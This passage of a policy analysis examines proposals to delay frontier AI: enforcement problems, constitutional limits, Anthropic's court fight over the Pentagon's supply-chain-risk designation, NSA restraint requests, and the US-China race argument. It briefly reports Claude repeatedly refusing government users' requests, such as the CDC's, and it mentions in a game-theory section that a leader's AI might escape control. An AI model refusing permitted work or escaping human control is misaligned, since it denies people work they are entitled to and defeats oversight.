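Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A regulator enforcing a moratorium could ask chipmakers where they had sent their chips, inspect large data centres, and compare each centre's electricity use with the work its operator reported. These checks could show that a company had run a very large computation, but the regulator would need the company's records to tell whether the chips had trained a new model or answered customers' questions.

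A waiting period is even harder to check from outside, because chips can look equally busy whether researchers are using the new model or the old one. An inspector would need logs showing which model had written code or designed experiments. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its employees. Anthropic has begun to admit them, and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

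Records of chip sales aren't fully reliable either. Lau and colleagues note that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. A company can also rent computing power abroad without owning any chips.

Better algorithms will weaken any rule that depends on the amount of computation. Suppose a dangerous model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After two years, a company could train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁶ operations, too few to exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The July text lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover the model.

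The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A later order to withdraw the model can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. If the developer is foreign, a US regulator may never have had a chance to stop the release. A state could still regulate an employer that used the model, since the employer has an address and a payroll. Rules on how employers use AI may therefore remain enforceable after limits on its developers have failed.

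### Constitutional objections

Congress can regulate commerce between states, which clearly includes selling access to a frontier model. Companies challenging a delay would have better arguments based on free speech, fair procedure and property than on the limits of Congress's commerce power.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. An AI company might argue that a model's weights or answers are also speech, and that a law requiring approval before release is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before publication that courts rarely allow. The argument is strongest for a developer that wants to publish its weights for anyone to study, and much weaker for a training run, because training communicates nothing to the public.

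If a court accepted the free-speech argument, the licensing procedure would matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film censorship system and required censors to act quickly, go to court and prove their case. The FRONTIER Act's short orders come closer to this standard than a licensing system with no deadline for a decision.

Companies could also object to a halt that begins before they have had a hearing. But in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately and hold a hearing soon afterwards. A law must also be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The proposed ban on superintelligence would be open to challenge as too vague unless its final text included a workable test of what it covers.

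The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners demanded compensation for a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. The Supreme Court ruled that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking. A data-centre moratorium of similar length would have a good chance of withstanding the same claim. A company whose half-finished data centre stood empty for ten years would have a stronger case for compensation.

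### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

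The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which let a judge order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. The nonprofits cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Basu reports that Anthropic gave a similar warning in its prospectus for investors, which said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

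Under California's unfair competition law, a warning about a possible catastrophe doesn't prove that training a model is an unfair business practice today. Private plaintiffs must also show that the practice has already cost them money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. AI companies can also argue that California's legislature considered the same dangers when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. California courts sometimes refuse to decide unfair competition claims that would require them to set complex economic policy, and halting frontier AI would be a major policy decision.

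The nonprofits may still benefit if the case gets far enough for them to demand internal documents, which could show what the companies knew about particular dangers. If they won an order to stop development, it would not bind competitors they had not sued.

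## How defence and intelligence work ties governments to AI companies

The US government has several ties to AI companies, and each gives some official a reason to oppose a delay. The government buys frontier AI, runs it on classified networks and relies on AI companies for warnings about security flaws. It has also spent public money on the chip factories that supply these companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that the armed forces were waiting to use, and the Secretary of Defense might well object.

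An official may have a national-security reason to oppose a delay without acting on it, and someone who dislikes regulation in general may also cite national security. The most convincing evidence that defence ties influenced a decision would be a document written beforehand, such as a memo recommending against a delay because of a particular contract or weapons programme.

### The ties and how they could affect a delay

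#### Contracts and classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into the department's work, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). An official who has promised to deliver an AI project may oppose a delay that would leave it with an outdated model. If contracts have this effect, we would expect officials who run AI projects to oppose delays more often than colleagues with similar politics who don't run them.

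People also move between government and AI companies. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense, now leads OpenAI's national security initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such moves are common, and an official who hopes for a similar job has a reason not to annoy the companies. Zier's move doesn't show that a company influenced any decision.

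Before a company can work on classified networks, the government must clear it to handle secrets. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting. A classified project can't quickly switch to a company without clearance, so an official might resist halting one of the few cleared suppliers. If a regulator halted one company's model but spared a cleared company's model that had done equally badly in the same tests, that would suggest the clearance had influenced the decision.

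#### Military dependence on a model

The military depends on an AI model if its operations would suffer without the model. In March 2026, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quoted a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and that the Pentagon was using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

A government that depends on an AI model has a strong reason to oppose withdrawing it, but a weaker reason to oppose delaying the next version. If analysts use a model to sort intelligence reports and a regulator holds back the next version for 90 days, the analysts would keep using the current one. To show that dependence had prevented a delay, one would need evidence that commanders wanted the new model for a task the old one couldn't do.

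#### Information about security flaws

Frontier models can find weaknesses in software, and the companies that develop them tell the government about some of these weaknesses. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an Anthropic pilot programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. One analyst at Booz Allen, a government contractor, reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how many were serious or how many have been fixed.

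An official responsible for government networks may fear that a delay would let a foreign power find the next flaw first, and that a strictly regulated company would share less information with the government. A drop in voluntary reports after a new rule would support the second fear, but the fear could influence the official's decision even if reports never dropped.

#### Chips and energy

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside about $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States. In 2025 the federal government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, and President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and their power supplies. A long halt to AI training would reduce demand for the chips and power stations that these policies support, and officials might not want to admit that they had supported too many. Evidence that these investments influence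 decisions about a delay could include a cost estimate that counted such losses against it, or legislators who opposed it only after their districts had won a factory.

These policies conflict most directly with a moratorium on data centres, and hardly at all with a rule requiring a person to review dismissals.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-documented conflict between these ties and a restriction on AI began with a limit that a company wrote into its own contracts.

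US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target by itself.

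In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add limits of its own.

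#### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before others. President Biden also used it in 2023 to require AI companies to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that requirement in 2025.

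It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, or that Claude without those restrictions was a product it didn't sell. The Pentagon could have replied that a supplier shouldn't be able to avoid the act by writing restrictive terms. The Pentagon never invoked the act, so no court had to decide the question.

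Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Claude as a danger to military systems and the other as essential to them.

#### The designation

Anthropic refused the terms. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed an order that broad.

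On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that no American company was known to have received this designation before. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed the company about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

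### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic sued over one statute in San Francisco and over the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under the second statute go directly to that court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
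| Who can act | Secretary of Defense, for national security systems | Head of a federal agency, for covered information technology |
| Advance notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Won in August 2026 | Lost in September 2026 |

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the *Workday* case, temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and the designation under Section 3252. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

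#### Why the D.C. Circuit sided with the Pentagon in April

Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation until the court ruled on the case. To decide such a request, a court considers how likely the company is to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory can't repair, and how a suspension would affect the government and the public.

In its April order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, without deciding whether it was legal. In reaching this decision, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but described its interests as mainly financial. They weighed these against making the military keep an unwanted supplier of "vital AI technology" during a war, and said they would not lightly override the Pentagon's judgement on national security.

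Lin and the D.C. Circuit saw the harm to the military differently. Lin was mostly dealing with a punishment that reached far beyond the Pentagon's own purchases, so blocking it would do the military little harm, while the D.C. Circuit was dealing with what the Pentagon and its contractors could use in military work.

#### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic in August

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under Section 3252. Congress wrote that section to deal with covert threats such as malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

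The evidence for Trump and Hegseth's decisions was thin. The whole official rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after they had announced the decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on his warning.

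The remaining concern was that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it. She accepted that courts should defer to the government on security, but not when it can't point to any basis for its fear. She cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court wrote that security concerns do not justify "abdication of the judicial role".

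#### The September ruling and the request for a rehearing

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court noted that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble with refusals in 2025 while using the ordinary commercial version.

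The majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover this training, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Anthropic's years of campaigning for AI safety without retaliation support that finding, but Michael's memo included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

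Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have limited "manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception, like the other conduct the statute lists. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that under the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk just because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Former security officials supported the request, including Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on November 18. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s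 Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the Section 3252 designation, and other federal agencies can use Anthropic's products.

### What the dispute suggests about delay

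The dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of a model shows how quickly a government can come to treat a supplier's restriction as a security threat. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for secret work while both disputed limits were in force. Nobody in the case was trying to delay AI, but a company that refused to deliver a new model until it had finished safety tests might face similar pressure if the Pentagon wanted the model sooner.

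The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to a supplier controlling them. Michael had complained that Anthropic wanted the military to telephone for permission before making an exception. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contracts may leave the Pentagon more room to interpret the limits. Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon announced in February "safety theater".

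The Pentagon's response also weakens the claim that the military can't spare a leading model. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" three days before ordering its removal, during preparations for a war or shortly before one. By September 11, the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That took about seven months and depended on having other suppliers. A delay that applied to every company would leave no newer model to switch to, but the military could keep the models it had.

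Judicial deference to the executive on security can slow AI as well as speed it up, depending on which the executive wants. Suppose the Commerce Secretary used the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model that could help terrorists make a weapon, and the company asked a court to lift the order. A judge who followed the D.C. Circuit's April reasoning would weigh the company's lost revenue against the executive's security judgement, and would probably leave the order in place.

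Section 4713 would give less help to an official who wanted to overturn a state employment law, because it governs what federal agencies buy. For example, a vendor might comply with California's SB 947 by making its personnel software block each dismissal until a person had reviewed it. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading, the Pentagon might call that feature a supply-chain risk and stop buying the software, but every other employer in California would still have to obey the law.

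### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). In their account, the relevant audience will tolerate measures such as secrecy or skipping the usual procedures only if someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival and the audience accepts that claim. The theory covers real threats as well as false ones.

Trump and Hegseth tried to present a contract dispute as a national-security emergency. Trump wrote that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk, and agencies with no military role quickly obeyed him. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Lin did not accept that the emergency justified skipping the usual procedures, but the D.C. Circuit accepted much of the Pentagon's case.

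The same thing could happen to employment rules. The Justice Department tried this when it described laws like Colorado's as threats to national security. To go further, officials would have to persuade judges or legislators that, for example, letting rejected job applicants ask for human review would endanger national security. The most common argument for such urgency is that a delay would let China overtake the United States.

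### Exemptions for national security

Legislators can try to avoid this conflict by leaving defence out of a law. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so private contractors can benefit from it too. EU treaties also leave national security to the member states.

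The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a vendor sells the same program to an army to choose targets and to a bank to choose job applicants, the Act covers the product and the bank's use of it, but not the army's use. If the army later lends a military system to a civilian employment office, the office must follow the Act.

The defence exemption in California's SB 947 is much narrower. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty also excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

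#### Whether exemptions make civilian rules easier to pass

An exemption for defence work should make a civilian rule easier to justify, since officials can't reasonably say that the rule endangers work it doesn't cover. The defence ministry also has less reason to lobby against the rule.

It is hard to establish whether this has happened in practice. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, already excluded military AI, and member states later secured a broader exclusion for national security. The Act passed, but there is no version without the exemption to compare it with. Exempting defence also did not resolve other obstacles, namely late standards and worries about competitiveness, and the EU postponed the Act's employment duties.

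Exempting defence also wouldn't address the Justice Department's argument, which concerns AI adoption across the whole economy. By that argument, even a law that applied only to restaurants and insurers could be a security problem.

Exemptions work less well for frontier models, because one training run can produce a model that both banks and armies can use. A law could let the armed forces use a finished model while delaying its release to the public. But if a training moratorium exempted military projects, a company could train a model for the Pentagon and sell it to everyone once the moratorium ended. Without the exemption, the moratorium would also delay the military's next model.

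Autonomous weapons and surveillance by intelligence agencies are among the most dangerous uses of AI, and the EU's AI Act does not regulate either when the purpose is exclusively military or national security. Other laws still apply, including human rights law and the laws of war. But where AI law exempts the military, a supplier's contract may contain the only limits written specifically for AI. The D.C. Circuit's decision allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier that insists on such limits.

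### When security agencies ask for restraint

Security officials don't always want AI to move faster. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, recently asked two companies to slow down.

#### The NSA's request about cryptography

The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed the request when the report appeared.

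*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the government's dealings with the companies to "a secret regulatory regime". According to the article's text, as reposted by interstice (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

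The companies responded publicly on December 5 with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

interstice also highlights a claim in the article that the NSA had privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models. If that is right, a security agency has already delayed models without a public rule. Federal testing is voluntary, so companies that accepted a rejection may have done so partly to protect their government contracts. Close ties can therefore give the government a way to slow a company down, as well as a reason not to.

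This kind of delay is a poor substitute for a law. A company can refuse an informal request, and outsiders can't check whether it has complied or whether the agency has treated competitors alike. The NSA also asked for restraint on a subject that threatened the government's own secrets. It would have no similar reason to act if a model put only claims clerks' jobs at risk.

#### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

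Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was less certain.

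Anthropic made this decision itself, so it is weaker evidence that security agencies want restraint than the NSA's request is. The agencies had little reason to object, since Anthropic briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use Mythos and later gave government partners access. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model in April, while the Pentagon was defending its claim that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

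On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public had waited about two months, during which some government agencies could use Mythos. Security officials may accept a delay in public release more readily than a halt to training, which would also delay their own access to new models.

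## The argument that delay would hand the lead to China

US officials who oppose slowing frontier AI usually argue that China would carry on and take the lead. This argument counts against rules about jobs, as well as limits on training, only if five claims are true.

1. Leading in frontier AI gives a country a large security advantage.
2. A delay would forfeit the US lead.
3. China would not match the delay.
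4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of continuing at full speed.
5. Restrictions on AI in the workplace would slow frontier AI too.

Someone who accepts everything on this list except the last claim can oppose a training moratorium and still support California's rules on dismissals.

### Who makes the argument

On September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said on CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But Trump also said "we can put guardrails", and Johnson wanted "some safety measures", as Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports. Both were responding to calls to slow the development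 of new models, not to laws on hiring or dismissal.

The leader of a technology trade group also used the argument to support the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, including those on hiring software, calling it "important in the race against China" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

Amodei takes an intermediate position. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he called the argument that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct". In November 2026 he still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thought companies had to slow down. He also warned, as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore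 wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his company would benefit commercially.

### What a lead is worth

The best evidence of a security advantage comes from hacking. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then a leading Chinese model, with the best US models on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. The US models took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. A government that wanted to attack or defend computer networks would prefer the US models.

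It is less clear how long such an advantage lasts. Arbel and Tokson point out that competition in AI has no finish line, unlike a race to the Moon. Rivals also learn from each other. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining its methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could make its lead permanent only by using it to cripple its rival, and that even very advanced AI might not disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to a network.

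Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, agree that there is no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion, that a country must always stay ahead. They compare the race to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, and worry that if China briefly drew level, its leaders might see a temporary opportunity to attack Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the reverse danger, in which Beijing moves against Taiwan because American companies, using chips made there, seem close to a decisive breakthrough. Both dangers arise when one side expects the balance to shift suddenly against it. They give a country reason to avoid falling behind, but not to seek the largest possible lead.

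Recursive self-improvement could make a lead last longer, because the leading country's AI would help build better AI before its rival's could. Arbel and Tokson doubted this in May 2026, arguing that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. The case for a longer lead has become stronger since then. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it helps to build its successors, but he also gives this as his main reason for slowing down.

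Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military dominance when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Nobody has given a convincing answer. A lead of several months is valuable for cyber operations and perhaps for intelligence work, but it would decide a conflict between nuclear powers only if AI self-improvement went much further than it has so far.

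### How much of the lead a delay would cost

Several organisations have estimated the US lead in months, usually by finding the older US model that a new Chinese model matches. The estimates in the table come from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, two articles in Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*) and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

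| Estimate by | When in 2026 | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | May | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | About 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November | Up to 9 months |
| ChinaTalk | December | 6 to 7 months, or about 2 more counting unreleased models |

The British and Mozilla figures cover only open-weight models. Most of the estimates also rely on release dates, which probably understates the US lead, because US companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The lead may have grown in the autumn, when the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and US companies made it harder to train rival models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation.

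Other measures, which compare performance scores, make the gap look tiny. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives a US lead of 2.7% in March 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3% in October. A 3% difference in scores can still represent several months of work.

Most of the proposed delays are shorter than the lead. Amodei's waiting period would be 60 to 90 days for each model. The FRONTIER Act would allow 135 days without a renewal. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would use up almost all of a seven-month lead if China continued at full speed. A data-centre moratorium with no end date could cause a delay longer than the lead if it lasted long enough to slow training. Many proposed safety rules would cause no delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The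 Race With China* lists duties to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities, and argues that they are cheap.

A waiting period applies to every new model, so the delays add up. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait stretched the time needed to build each model from 180 days to 200. If Chinese companies still took 180 days, the US would lose 20 days with each model, and a seven-month lead would last between five and six years. If AI sped up research so that a new model took 30 days without the wait and 70 with it, the lead would last about a year. Faster self-improvement therefore strengthens the argument against delay, though it also strengthens the argument for delay.

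#### How Chinese companies follow American ones

Much of China's progress depends on American progress, but these calculations treat the two as independent. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies train on American models' answers, buy training data once it has become cheaper, and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice the present gap.

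If US companies kept new models from the public for an extra six months, Chinese companies couldn't learn from them during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Amodei's waiting period wouldn't have this advantage, because Chinese companies could study a new model as soon as it went on sale.

A cap on the computing power that US companies use for research would shrink the US lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that the cap would eliminate it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. He calculates that a US company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor might do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up part of that advantage and still keep pace. He also suggests that companies might lose little by slowing down, because safety failures have already forced OpenAI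 to pause work and cancel a release.

Both analyses depend on keeping advanced chips away from China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If export controls failed during a slowdown, the United States could lose its lead much faster than estimated.

Even a good estimate may not settle the matter, because nobody has agreed on how large a lead would be enough. When Qian asked people in Washington, none had a clear answer. People who want to get further ahead before slowing down can always say the lead is still too small.

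### Whether China would slow down

China already regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they can delay a release without slowing research.

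China also has rules about AI and work. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms require platforms that schedule work, such as delivery apps, to protect workers' pay and rest. Chinese tribunals have ruled against companies that dismissed employees because AI could do their jobs. If such rules weaken a country's position in the AI race, China's own rules would weaken its position somewhat too.

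In its official statements, China's government favours cooperation but does not promise restraint. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for joint work on safety and for using AI throughout the economy. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the essay, Amodei asked for both China's cooperation and continued limits on its chips, so the hostile reply doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer without the limits.

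Some Chinese officials worry about the technology. Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* predicts that a Chinese company will soon build a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, and discusses whether Beijing will then license such models, lock them down or let companies release them. Beijing already censors chatbots, so it probably would not ignore a model that could break into its networks. The US and Chinese governments have also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

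The claim that China would never slow down is too strong. But China has not promised to match an American delay, and its existing rules do not limit how fast companies train new models. If the US government slowed down now, it could count only on China's shortage of chips to hold Chinese companies back.

### The race as a game

Game theory shows why two countries might both race even if both would prefer to slow down. Suppose each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell of the table lists the United States' payoff first and China's second.

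| | China delays | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US delays | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China delays, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by delaying, where 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by delaying. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 if they had both delayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it matches what Trump and Johnson seem to have in mind.

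Suppose racing alone is dangerous, perhaps because the leader might lose control of its own AI, and the danger lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. If China delays, the United States now does better by delaying too. Joint delay is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. But joint racing is also stable, since a country that delays alone still gets only 1.

The outcome now depends on whether each country trusts the other to delay. If the United States thinks China will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 1 + 2p on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5p, so delay is better only if p is more than two-thirds. Verification could raise p. If the danger also reduced the payoff from joint racing to 0.5, a country would do better to delay even if its rival raced. People who think superintelligence would escape anyone's control believe the payoffs look like this. Arbel and Tokson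 describe building it before anyone knows how to make it safe as a "race toward a brick wall".

So officials may disagree about racing simply because they have different views of the danger. The game also leaves out that real governments choose repeatedly, can slow down a little and can watch what the other side does.

#### A model of how much safety a leader can afford

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team in a race choose how careful to be. A team can move ahead by taking fewer precautions, but if the winner has been careless, its AI may cause a disaster. When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader's level of safety is

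s = Δ / e

Here, s is the chance of avoiding a disaster and can't exceed 1. The leader's advantage in ability, Δ, is on the same scale as s. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind its rival winning, to 1, if it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

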